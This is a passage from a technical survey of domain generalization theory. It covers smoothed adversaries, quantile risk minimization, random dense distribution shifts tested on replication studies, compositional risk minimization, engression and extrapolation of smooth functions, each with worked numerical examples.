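for whichever ε makes the sum smallest. The second term covers regions too small to count. Because N(ε) appears inside a logarithm, raising it from 60 to 6 million increases the first term by only 37% when T = 10,000. A learner who does not know the family has a weaker guarantee. For ERM, under a mild extra condition on ρ and with one function generating the labels, the first term is proportional to N(ε) itself.

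When N(ε) is finite and at least 3d, some class with VC dimension at most d forces regret of at least the smaller of √(εdT ln(N(ε)/d)) and εT, again up to a constant. A finite list of domains is always learnable eventually, but a long list can keep a learner's regret high for as long as the learner is likely to be in use.

### Reweighting relative to a hidden measure

A bounded form of reweighting is therefore a condition for learning. Under ordinary smoothness, the adversary can choose only distributions that multiply the base measure's density at each input by a weight between 0 and 1/σ. Unlike the weights in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, these apply to single inputs instead of whole domains, are never negative, and multiply a base measure that need not be related to the training domains.

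The training domains can serve as the base measure. With m of them, no mixture exceeds m times the even mixture anywhere, so every mixture is smooth with σ = 1/m. A bounded affine combination that is a real distribution is also smooth relative to the even mixture, with

σ = 1/(m(1 + (m − 1)α))

On Colored MNIST, with its weights of 8 and −7, σ is 1/16. The learner can sample from the base measure, so the bound with ln(1/σ) applies, and ln 16 is only about 2.8. This agrees with the earlier finding that the hard cases for negative weights depend on combinations that are not distributions.

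But μ may also cover inputs that every training domain misses. Suppose none of the training hospitals has patients over 70, but these patients make up 20% of μ. A new hospital that treats only patients over 70, in the same proportions as μ, is then an allowed domain for any σ up to 0.2. No weighted combination of the training hospitals could represent it. The regret bound limits how often an adversary can find such unfamiliar regions, and hence the total number of avoidable mistakes over a long sequence, but the learner cannot use it to determine when the last of these mistakes has happened.

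The existence of μ is an assumption about future domains that past data cannot confirm. The distributions from any finite set of hospitals, whether three or three hundred, have a base measure, namely their average. Whether that measure would also dominate the distributions from the next three hundred hospitals depends on the process that generates them.

Smoothness also restricts only the inputs. The relation between inputs and labels can change every round, and regret compares the learner with a single classifier, which those changes also hurt. In the example of three domains on a line, there are no inputs, so every sequence satisfies the condition with σ = 1, and the condition doesn't restrict which of A, B or C comes next. The theorem therefore helps with inputs that training missed, but not with relations outside the training range.

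### What linear classifiers gain

The impossibility result depends on requiring the learner to succeed for every class with finite VC dimension. The adversary defeats the learner with a class built for the purpose, which orders the regions in a way that may have no natural meaning. A learner that only has to match the best classifier in one particular class may be able to handle more families.

Blanchard and Kpotufe characterize which pairs of a function class and a family of distributions are learnable, using critical regions defined recursively. An input belongs to the critical region of depth k if, whichever label it receives, the adversary can still reach the critical region of depth k − 1 with probability at least ε. The pair is learnable against an adaptive adversary if and only if, for every ε, there is a depth beyond which the adversary can no longer reach a critical region with probability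 at least ε.

For ordinary thresholds, this only requires the base measure to dominate the family on intervals. Suppose the first domain consists of the point 1/2, the second of 1/4 and 3/4, the third of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and so on, with equal probabilities within each domain. No two domains share an input, so there are infinitely many disjoint regions that each have mass 1 under some domain, and some generalized threshold class is unlearnable. Ordinary thresholds are still learnable, because the later domains spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so none of them concentrates on a short interval, and the base measure can give extra mass to the few points of the early domains.

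For linear classifiers, which label an input by the side of a flat boundary it falls on, the base measure has to dominate only on slabs, the sets of inputs between two parallel boundaries. The condition therefore concerns the data along one direction at a time, with the same base measure for all directions. In the example with 20 noisy inputs, the density ratio was as high as 1.2 million, but along any single direction it is at most about 2.4, however many inputs there are. Blanchard and Kpotufe also prove that an adaptive adversary can make linear classifiers unlearnable only if an oblivious one can, though it may slow the learner down.

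In both cases, the learner does not need to know the family. For thresholds without label noise, it is enough to follow the rule from the start of this section and predict 1 up to the highest input so far labelled 1. For linear classifiers, the learner finds the two regions where all classifiers that fit the past data agree, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1, and gives a new input the label of the nearer region. Blanchard and Kpotufe extend this to arbitrary labels. The results also cover polynomial classifiers of limited degree and the last layer of a neural network whose input features to that layer stay fixed.

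The price is a weaker standard of comparison, since even the best linear classifier may make many mistakes.

A simple class also does not help when domains can lie arbitrarily far out in the same direction. Suppose that for every whole number there is a domain whose inputs cluster tightly around it. The clusters occupy infinitely many disjoint intervals, so no base measure dominates them, even on intervals. In a game of T rounds, the adversary can use the binary search to place a threshold among the first 2^T clusters, and the learner will again be wrong about half the time.

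## Domains and shifts drawn at random

A smoothed adversary has limits, but within them it still chooses whatever costs the learner most. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that real shifts are rarely adversarial in this sense. A less pessimistic model treats every domain, past or future, as an independent draw from one distribution over domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, trace this view to a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott. The original goal was the lowest average risk:

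min_f E_d[R_d(f)]

Here E_d is the average over randomly drawn domains d. A new domain need not be a mixture of the training domains, because they are related only by being drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose the domains' means on the line follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A, B and C, with means 0, 2 and 5, are then all ordinary draws, and about 7% of domains have a mean at least as high as C's. The best single predictor, β = 2, has an average risk of 5, of which 1 comes from noise within domains and 4 from differences between their means.

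### Why the number of domains matters most

A learner who doesn't know this distribution can predict the average of all the training outcomes. With m domains and n cases from each, the expected risk on a new domain is

5 + 4/m + 1/(mn)

Three domains with 10,000 cases each give 6.33, while 100 domains with 10 cases each give 5.04 with a thirtieth of the data. Adding cases to each domain shrinks only the last term, which is already tiny.

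The same thing happens with any predictor fixed in advance. Its risks on the m training domains are m independent observations of a random quantity, so their average typically differs from the true average risk by an amount of order 1/√m, even with unlimited data from each domain. Ten thousand patients from one hospital share its scanner and diagnostic practices, so they count as one observation of how hospitals differ.

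Cumulative regret is also more informative when domains are drawn at random. A fixed predictor's average loss over many rounds approaches its average risk over the distribution of domains. The average loss of the best predictor in hindsight therefore approaches the lowest attainable average risk, and as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, the average loss of a learner with sublinear regret must approach it too.

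Here the next domain is another draw from the same distribution, so past regret limits future risk, which it does not do against an adversary. On the line, ERM starting from β = 1 has an expected regret of about 25.7 after 100 rounds. If we pick one of its 100 predictors at random, the expected risk on a new domain is therefore at most 0.26 above the minimum of 5. But that minimum is an average over domains, and the risk at β = 2 is still 10 on C.

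### Low risk with a stated probability

A low average can conceal a few hospitals where the predictor fails. Minimizing the worst risk has the opposite drawback, since one very unusual hospital can determine the predictor for all the others. Eastwood and colleagues propose a criterion between the two, quantile risk minimization (QRM). It looks for the predictor with the lowest level t that its risk stays within on at least a share q of domains:

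minimize t over f and t, subject to Pr_d(R_d(f) ≤ t) ≥ q

Setting q = 1 gives the worst-case risk, ignoring domains that have probability zero. Setting q = 0.5 minimizes the median risk, which is the same as minimizing the average risk if the median and average are equal for every predictor.

Suppose that 60% of new domains are like A, 35% are like B and 5% are like C:

| Criterion | β | Risk on A | Risk on B | Risk on C |
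|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.95 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 17.40 |
| QRM, q = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| QRM, q = 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| QRM, q = 0.99, or worst case | 2.5 | 7.25 | 1.25 | 7.25 |

At q = 0.9 the predictor is allowed to fail on a tenth of domains, so QRM ignores C and balances A against B. At q = 0.99 it can no longer ignore C. At q = 0.9 QRM would make the same choice even if C's mean were 500, because its criterion counts the domains above t but doesn't measure how far above t they are. Where a rare failure could be disastrous, it is safer to minimize the average risk in the worst tail, which the finance literature calls the superquantile.

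In practice the learner has only the risks on the training domains, so the method's empirical version puts a small bell curve around each of these risks, adds the curves up and minimizes the q-quantile of the result. Without this smoothing, the distribution would end at the highest training risk, as if no new domain could be worse. A simpler variant fits one normal curve to the risks and minimizes their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation (1.28 at q = 0.9 and 2.33 at q = 0.99). As q approaches 1, the standard deviation dominates the objective and the method favours predictors with equal risks, much as V-REx does. With training data from A and B alone, the method also gives β = 1 at every q above one half.

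Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two kinds of error. With m domains and n cases in each, there is a high probability that, for all predictors at once, the estimated q-quantile of the risk is within ε₁ of the true (q − ε₂)-quantile. The error in the risk, ε₁, goes to zero as n grows, and the error in the probability, ε₂, goes to zero as m grows. The theorem doesn't restrict the type of shift, so it covers changes in the relation between inputs and outputs as well as changes in the inputs.

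Many test domains are needed to show that a predictor's risk is low on nearly all domains. Suppose an auditor tests a finished predictor on m randomly chosen new domains, and its risk is at most t on all of them. If only 95% of all domains met that standard, the chance of this result would be 0.95^m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. To support a claim about 99% of domains, the auditor would need 299 test domains, while most image benchmarks in this field have four to six domains in total.

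One exception is iWildCam, where the task is to identify 182 animal species in photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Eastwood and colleagues report the following test risks:

| Method | Average over cameras | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| QRM, q = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
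| QRM, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| QRM, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest maximum. QRM also had a lower average than ERM, which is odd because ERM targets the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative, or that the test cameras were harder than random draws would be. If the second explanation is right, the method's main assumption did not hold in the experiment that best supports it.

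They also tested it on a molecular dataset with 44,930 training domains. ERM had a slightly lower average risk there (0.051, against 0.053 for QRM at q = 0.99), but QRM reduced the highest risk from 16.04 to 7.16. With an average of 3.6 molecules per domain, though, one difficult molecule can produce an extreme risk, so the maximum reveals little about differences between domains. (The table's quantiles for group DRO and invariant risk minimization repeat those from the camera data, apparently by mistake.)

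### One shift as the sum of many small changes

A distribution over domains does not by itself specify how any one domain differs from the rest. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) models unintended differences between domains. Its main example is research teams that try to follow the same protocol but deviate from it in many small ways.

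Such a shift is called dense because it affects every part of the distribution a little. A sparse shift, such as covariate shift, may be large but leaves some part untouched. Methods that search for an unchanged mechanism rely on sparsity, and under a dense shift there may be no such mechanism.

The model starts from an original distribution P over whole cases, inputs and outcomes together. It divides the possible cases into K pieces of equal probability and gives each piece an independent, positive random weight W_k. The probability of an event E in the new domain is then

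Q(E) = Σ P(E | piece k) × W_k / (W_1 + … + W_K)

Now take any numerical quantity φ, such as a patient's age or outcome. Each piece contributes a small random amount to the change in φ's mean, and by the central limit theorem these contributions add up to an approximately normal distribution:

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] ≈ Normal(0, δ² Var_P(φ)), with δ² = Var(W) / (K E[W]²)

The strength δ is the same for every φ. If K = 100 and the weights have a standard deviation of half their mean, δ is 0.05. Average age, average income and average outcome then each move by about 5% of their own standard deviation. The shifts in average age and income are therefore evidence of how far the average outcome is likely to have moved, even without any outcome data.

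Relations between inputs and outcomes shift too. For a group G of inputs, the variance of the change in the mean outcome is δ² Var_P(Y | G) / P(G), so small groups shift most. With δ = 0.05 and an outcome whose standard deviation is 10 points, the mean for a group that makes up 4% of the population typically moves by 2.5 points, while the mean for the whole population moves by about 0.5.

Recruiting more people from the new domain does not remove this uncertainty. At δ = 0.05, even an unlimited number of them would be no more informative about a mean under P than 400 people sampled directly from P.

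This is still reweighting, but the weights are random and apply to small pieces of the population. With only a few training domains and many pieces, a new domain will almost never be an exact mixture of the old ones. Weighting whole domains can nevertheless improve prediction, because independent random changes partly cancel when averaged.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler used this idea to predict incomes in Texas and Washington from data on California and Puerto Rico. They gave each training source one weight. Their method kept the error low when they added the Puerto Rican data, while equal weighting and importance weighting did not.

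The changes in different domains can also be correlated. In data on gene activity from 44 human tissues, Jeong and Rothenhäusler compared tissues using the covariances of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes. A straight line accounted for 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues but only 2% for another.

When the domains' deviations from the target are correlated, negative weights can be useful even if the weighted combination doesn't represent a real domain. If B deviates from the target in exactly the same direction as A but twice as far, weights of 2 on A and −1 on B cancel both deviations. The data must show that the deviations are related in this way, and two domains on a line are not enough to show this.

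### 680 replication studies

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin and colleagues tested the random-shift model on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The Pipeline project covered 10 hypotheses about moral judgment, and its leader invited laboratories whose participants seemed suitable for replicating the original findings. Many Labs 1 covered well-known effects, such as the influence of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses, and any laboratory could volunteer. Each test of one hypothesis at one site counts as a study, which gives 140 studies from Pipeline and 540 from Many Labs. Together, these 680 studies cover 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

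For each hypothesis, they took every ordered pair of sites that had tested it, about 20,750 pairs in all. They used the full data from the first site but only the participants' characteristics from the second, such as age, gender and ethnicity. From these they computed a 95% prediction interval for the second site's estimate and checked whether the actual estimate fell inside it.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the estimate less than 95% of the time. Intervals computed after reweighting the first site's participants to match the second's also fell short of 95%, and some contained the estimate less often than the unadjusted intervals. Reweighting often failed to bring the estimates closer together, and the method's formula for the remaining uncertainty allowed only for sampling error. Jin and colleagues chart the coverage for each hypothesis but give no overall figure.

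They then measured the two parts of the shift on a common scale. For the covariate shift, they divided the difference in each characteristic's mean by its standard deviation and took the root mean square across characteristics. For the conditional shift, they took the difference in effect that remained after reweighting and divided it by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome measure that the covariates do not explain. On this scale, the covariate shift was larger than the conditional shift for most pairs of sites, and pairs with larger covariate shifts tended to have larger conditional shifts.

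Without standardization this pattern disappears, and the conditional shift usually looks much larger than the covariate shift. Under the random-shift model, if the covariates account for only 4% of the variance in the outcome measure, the conditional part of the difference is typically about five times the covariate part, even though both come from random changes of the same strength. The decomposition studies that attributed most differences between sites to conditional shift are therefore compatible with this model.

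The result leads to an interval equal to the reweighted estimate plus or minus the covariate shift times the standard deviation of the unexplained part. If the characteristics differ by 0.15 standard deviations and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 4, the interval is the estimate ± 0.6. It requires no outcomes from the new site, and it reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses in both projects.

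The model makes this bound plausible but does not guarantee 95% coverage. If there are many covariates and both shifts are equally strong, the ratio of the conditional measure to the covariate measure is approximately standard normal, so it lies between −1 and 1 only 68% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a conditional shift about half as strong as the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues also mention a bound of 0.75 times the normal quantile, which would make a 95% interval about 1.5 times as wide.

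A more flexible version estimates the range of the ratio from other hypotheses tested at the same sites. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage and were nearly as short as those of an ideal method given the true range.

For comparison, Jin and colleagues computed worst-case intervals, which allow for any conditional shift up to a set Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). In the first comparison, they set this limit at the 99th percentile of the divergences between sites, which required outcome data that a real user would not have. The worst-case intervals also reached the target coverage, but they were much wider, even though the calculation ignored some of the uncertainty.

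The random-shift model suggests why they were so wide. With the 100 pieces from the earlier example, a typical random shift moves a mean by 0.05 standard deviations, because the changes mostly cancel. An adversary with the same total divergence could make all 100 changes push in one direction and move the mean by about 0.5 standard deviations, ten times as far.

### When researchers choose the differences

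Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where experimenters try to keep everything the same across sites and any differences are accidental. If one site recruits students and another deliberately recruits middle-aged people, the model may not apply. Their method is most dangerous when a study recruits participants to match the old site exactly on every recorded characteristic. The measured covariate shift and the width of the interval are then both zero, however much the participants differ in other ways.

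Jin and colleagues examined a milder violation using four hypotheses and 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be diverse. The covariate shift still exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, usually by a wider margin than before, so the intervals had valid coverage but were much longer than necessary. They think this happened because researchers who want diverse groups diversify the characteristics they can observe. This is reassuring about one kind of deliberate choice, but four hypotheses are too few to show that deliberate differences between domains usually make the intervals too long rather than too short.

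### New kinds of domain

The obvious objection to all these methods is that a new kind of domain is not drawn from the old distribution. Eastwood and colleagues concede that domains are rarely independent draws in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose making the assumption true by design, by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying the system at all US hospitals. Random selection justifies generalizing from the sample to all hospitals that exist at the time, but not to hospitals that open later, as they acknowledge, or to existing ones that change their equipment.

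Dependence between training domains can make estimates much less precise, even when new domains contain nothing new. Suppose 100 training hospitals share a supplier that other hospitals do not use, which gives their means a correlation of 0.2. Their average then estimates the mean for hospitals in general only about as precisely as the average of five independent hospitals would.

The harm from a new kind of domain depends on the criterion. If 5% of future domains come from outside the old distribution, a predictor that met its risk limit on 90% of the old domains will still meet it on at least 85.5% of future ones. The average risk has no such guarantee. On the line, if that 5% had a mean of 50, the average risk at β = 2 would rise from 5 to 120. QRM is therefore the more robust criterion, but its stated probability is only as accurate as the user's guess about how often new kinds of domain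 will appear, and the training domains contain no information about that.

The random-shift model is more restrictive, because its weights only make existing kinds of case more or less common. A state that changes its rules for food stamps also falls outside the model. This is a sparse shift, in which the state changes one mechanism, possibly by a lot, and leaves most others alone, whereas the model assumes many small accidental changes. The accidental differences among earlier states do not indicate how large the rule change will be.

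## Extrapolation from assumed structure

A learner can predict a domain unlike any earlier one if it knows enough about how the domains are built. For example, a new state may combine the food-stamp rule of one earlier state with the population of another. No mixture of the two earlier states matches the new state, but data from these and other states may be enough to predict it, given an assumption about how the rule and the population combine.

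### Weights on log-densities

Weights of −1.5 and 2.5 on the densities of A and B gave negative probabilities. The same weights on the logarithms of the densities do not. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 is −(y − μ)²/2, so the combination is

−1.5 × (−y²/2) + 2.5 × (−(y − 2)²/2) = −(y − 5)²/2 + 7.5

Taking the exponential gives the density of C multiplied by e^7.5, or about 1,808. Dividing by this number makes the total probability one and leaves exactly domain C. More generally, weights of 1 − w on A and w on B give a normal distribution with mean 2w and variance 1 for any w. At w = ½ the variance is still 1, while the even mixture of A and B has a variance of 2.

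The same thing happens on Colored MNIST, where weights of about 5.4 and −4.4 on the log-densities of the training domains reproduce the test domain. Swapping these weights makes 99.7% of the digits 5–9 green, whereas swapping the corresponding weights on the densities gave 160%, which is impossible.

An exponential is never negative, but its integral can be infinite. If B had a variance of 4, the weights −1.5 and 2.5 would produce a function that grows without limit as y moves away from zero, so it could not be normalized into a distribution.

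The right kind of weighting depends on how the domains arise. Weights on densities suit domains that contain the same hidden groups in different proportions, like the states with different shares of graduates. Weights on log-densities suit domains where separate factors each multiply the density. In both cases, the data from A and B don't determine which weights to use. Applied to log-densities, the mirror-image weights, 2.5 on A and −1.5 on B, give a valid normal distribution with mean −3.

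Labels can settle the choice. Suppose the learner also has data from a domain D with mean 3 and variance 1. B differs from A only in its scanner, D differs from A only in its patients, and C has B's scanner and D's patients. If scanner and patients contribute separate terms to the log-density, the log-density of C is that of B plus that of D minus that of A, up to a constant, so the learner can find C without any data from it. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the predicted mean is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5.

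### Compositional Risk Minimization

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki et al., 2025) turns this idea into a method for classifying images and text. Each input x belongs to a group with known attributes z = (z₁, …, z_m), such as the type of bird and the background. Some combinations of attributes appear only in the test data, but each individual attribute value occurs in training. The distribution of inputs within each group stays the same between training and test.

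The central assumption is that the inputs in each group follow an additive energy distribution:

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z)

An energy is a number that is low when the input fits an attribute. One energy measures how well a photograph fits "waterbird", and another measures how well it fits "land background". Z(z) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The energies can be almost any functions of the whole image, so the form allows very complicated distributions. But it excludes effects specific to a combination of attributes, such as a posture that waterbirds adopt only on land.

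Suppose the training data contain three of the four groups in Waterbirds. Writing each group as a row of zeros and ones shows how to obtain the fourth:

| Group | Weight | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum: waterbird on land | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

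The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of attribute combinations that can be written as a weighted sum of the training groups, with weights that add up to one. By Theorem 1, if a model of this form matches the true distribution of every training group, it also matches that of every group in the hull.

The proof is short. Write E(x, z) for the true sum of energies and Ê(x, z) for the learned one. If the two densities agree on a training group, taking logarithms shows that the sums differ only by a number C(z) that does not depend on x:

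Ê(x, z) = E(x, z) + C(z)

For a new group z′ in the hull with weights α_z, the sum of energies is the same weighted sum of the training groups' energies, because each attribute contributes its own term. Therefore

Ê(x, z′) = Σ α_z Ê(x, z) = E(x, z′) + Σ α_z C(z)

The last term is again a constant, and it disappears when the density is rescaled to have a total of one.

The theorem also assumes that every group gives positive probability density to every input. Images of waterbirds on land are therefore within the training support, though very rare. The energies must be accurate even for these images, which is much harder to achieve with a finite sample than the theorem implies.

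### From the theorem to a classifier

Modelling the full density of images is impractical, because Z(z) is an integral over all possible images. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) avoids this by training a classifier. Under the additive form, Bayes' rule makes the probability of group z given image x proportional to

exp(−E(x, z) + log p(z) − log Z(z))

The algorithm has two steps:

1. Use ERM to train a network that predicts all the attributes together. The network computes an energy for each attribute value, and each training group has a learned bias B(z) in place of log Z(z).
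2. Calculate a bias for every group, including the missing ones, from the training inputs:

B*(z) = log E_train[exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ p(z̃) exp(−E(x, z̃) − B(z̃))]

The sum in the denominator runs over the training groups. If the classifier is exact, this sum is the training density of x, apart from a factor that cancels. Dividing by this density turns an average over training inputs into an integral over all inputs, and that integral is Z(z). The second step is therefore a form of importance weighting and has its usual weakness, that a few inputs dominate the average when the new group is very different from the training groups.

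To classify a new image, CRM uses the calculated biases and replaces the groups' training frequencies with those expected in the test data. It then adds up the probabilities over the backgrounds to get the probability of each type of bird. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this gives the correct probabilities if the classifier from the first step is exact, the test frequencies are known and all test groups lie in the hull. In practice, they assume that all groups are equally frequent in the test data. An ordinary classifier of groups, by contrast, gives a probability of zero to any group missing from the training data, however much data it is trained on.

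### Experiments with a missing group

The tests of CRM removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of standard benchmarks and left the test data unchanged. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of missing group. Logit adjustment corrects a classifier's scores for group frequencies but does not extrapolate to new groups; its column shows the better of two versions.

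| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit adjustment | CRM | Group DRO with no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 91.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

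When the missing group was waterbirds on land, ERM reached 38.3%, group DRO 67.0% and CRM 83.7%. CRM had the highest average on all five datasets, but its lead over logit adjustment on Waterbirds is about the size of the standard error. The evidence for extrapolation is much clearer on CelebA, where the lead is 24 points. On the three image datasets, group DRO trained on every group did better than CRM trained with one group missing, so CRM only partly made up for the missing data.

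Using the biases learned in training instead of the calculated ones lowered CRM's score from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI.

In one version of MultiNLI, the group missing from training consisted of sentence pairs with a neutral relation and no negation words. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, well above logit adjustment's 20% but about what random guessing among three classes would give. With all groups present, CRM reached 74.7%. Either the additive form does not hold for these sentences or the network did not learn the energies accurately enough, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. On NICO++, where 23 of the 360 groups were missing from training, CRM scored 40.3% and V-REx 37.3%, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

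### Which groups the data determine

A small number of training groups can have a very large hull. With five attributes that each take ten values, 46 well-chosen groups determine all 100,000 combinations: one baseline group and the 45 groups that differ from it in a single attribute. If the groups are drawn at random instead, about 1,660 draws are enough to cover all the combinations with a probability of at least 90%, according to the bound of Mahajan and colleagues.

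Outside the hull, the training data don't determine a group's total energy. Suppose they contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Adding any function h(x) to the energy for "waterbird" and subtracting it from the energy for "water" leaves the totals for both training groups unchanged, but changes the total for waterbirds on land by h(x). Mahajan and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with two attributes, a model can fit every training group perfectly and still be wrong about a group outside the hull. A group whose background never appears in training, such as desert, is always outside the hull, and so is a hospital with a scanner that no earlier hospital used.

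Inside the hull, the predictor relies on the additive form to extrapolate beyond the data, and whether the data can test that form depends on the number of groups. Three groups out of four can't test it, because the energies have just enough freedom to fit almost any three distributions, so only the missing group could contradict the form. With extra groups, the learner can leave out a known group, predict it from the rest and compare the two. In a version of CelebA with five binary attributes, 31 of the 32 groups were available, and six would have been enough to determine the others. CRM led the next-best method by 28.9 points there, compared with 14 points with two attributes.

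CRM also needs attribute labels for every training example, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation. Benchmarks have such labels, but a hospital may not know which of its peculiarities affect the images.

If attributes interact, a model can include the interactions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives the log-density a term for each attribute and each permitted interaction. With ten yes-or-no attributes and interactions only between pairs, models that are equivalent on the 56 combinations with at most two attributes present are equivalent on all 1,024. This still assumes, without testing, that no three attributes interact, and weakening the assumption further would require more training groups.

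### Restricting the function

Besides attributes, a learner can use an assumption about the shape of the relation between inputs and outcomes. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, state that for such an assumption to allow extrapolation, any two functions it permits must agree everywhere if they agree throughout the training support. Straight lines meet this condition, since two points determine a line. If every continuous function is allowed, the condition fails, and for any predictor and any number c there is a model that fits the training data perfectly but in which the predictor's worst-case risk on new inputs exceeds the lowest attainable worst-case risk by at least c.

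Choosing the right transformation of the data can be enough to extrapolate. In an example from *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), a power law becomes a straight line when both input and outcome are on a logarithmic scale, so a linear fit on that scale has no error at any positive input, however far from the training data. A flexible model also extrapolates in a particular way, even if nobody chose it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that networks with the common ReLU activation quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin, so they fail on most nonlinear functions outside the training range.

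Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions that are sums of separate parts:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k)

Each part can be any function of its own feature. They prove that such models extrapolate when the distribution of each feature changes little but the features occur in new combinations. With two yes-or-no features, the rule is the one for Waterbirds again:

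f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

The proof also requires a well-conditioned covariance matrix, which rules out features that nearly always vary together in training. If older patients always had the newer scanner, the data could not separate the effect of age from the effect of the scanner. As with CRM, testing the assumed sum requires data with more combinations than are needed to determine its parts.

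### What noise reveals beyond the range

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, obtain information about the function outside the training range from the noise inside it. The usual model adds noise to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. Theirs adds it to the input:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose g is increasing, the noise has a median of zero and the training inputs run from 0 to 2. Suppose also that the 90th percentile of the outcomes at input 1.5 equals the median outcome at input 1.9. The 90th percentile of the noise must then be 0.4. The 90th percentile of the outcomes at input 2 is therefore g(2.4), which is the median outcome at input 2.4, although no training input was that high. Ordinary regression does not use this information because it estimates only the average or a single percentile. Engression does use it, because it fits the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, and it can extrapolate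 further when the noise is larger.

The learner can test this assumption with data within the training range. The distance of 0.4 should be the same wherever it is measured, whereas noise added to the outcome would make the distance shorter where g is steep and longer where it is flat. If g is a straight line, the two models are the same. The learner can't use these data to check whether the noise keeps the same distribution at higher inputs. In quadratic models where the noise assumption fails, Shen and Meinshausen find that engression falls back on a linear fit, which is at least a predictable kind of error.

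### Very smooth functions

Many quantities in physics and engineering depend on their inputs so smoothly that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function is holomorphic if the series also works for complex inputs. The values of a holomorphic function on a short interval determine it everywhere, but small errors in those values can cause very large errors when the function is extrapolated outside the interval.

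Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, show how far a learner can go without this instability. Their training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and the test inputs can have any distribution with coordinate i between −ω_i and ω_i. It may even lie entirely outside the training support, so the result needs no bound on the density ratio. With m examples and no noise, the largest error shrinks at the rate

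(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

for some p between 0 and 1. The function must be smooth enough to meet two conditions, one of which is

Σ b_i (ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε, with ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here ε is fixed, and a smaller b_i means the function is smoother in coordinate i. For p = ½, extending every coordinate's range by 10% requires the b_i to add up to less than ε/2.8. Doubling the range requires a sum below ε/51, so the function has to be about 18 times smoother by this measure. If the b_i fall fast enough, later coordinates can go much further beyond their training range than earlier ones.

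The rate gives little information about the error at ordinary sample sizes, since m / log⁴ m is only about 1.4 for 10,000 examples. In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow, the error outside the training distribution kept falling as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than the error inside it.

No finite set of examples can establish that a function is holomorphic, because a function with a sudden bend just beyond the data fits them equally well. Holomorphy can instead be proved for some problems, such as the solutions of several families of differential equations that Adcock and colleagues list, but nobody has a comparable proof for the relation between a tissue slide and a diagnosis.

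### Invariant risk minimization

Restricting the function helps with inputs missing from the training data, but not when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as it does when a shortcut stops working. Causal methods address this by assuming that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same while other parts of the system change.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns this assumption into a constraint on a representation φ of the inputs and the classifier β that uses it:

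minimize the average of R_d(β ∘ φ), subject to β minimizing R_d(· ∘ φ) for every d

This is hard to solve, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to β. A nonzero gradient means a different β would have lower risk in that domain. On the line, there are no inputs to represent and no β is optimal in both A and B, so the constraint cannot be satisfied. The penalized version gives β = 1, like most of the earlier methods.

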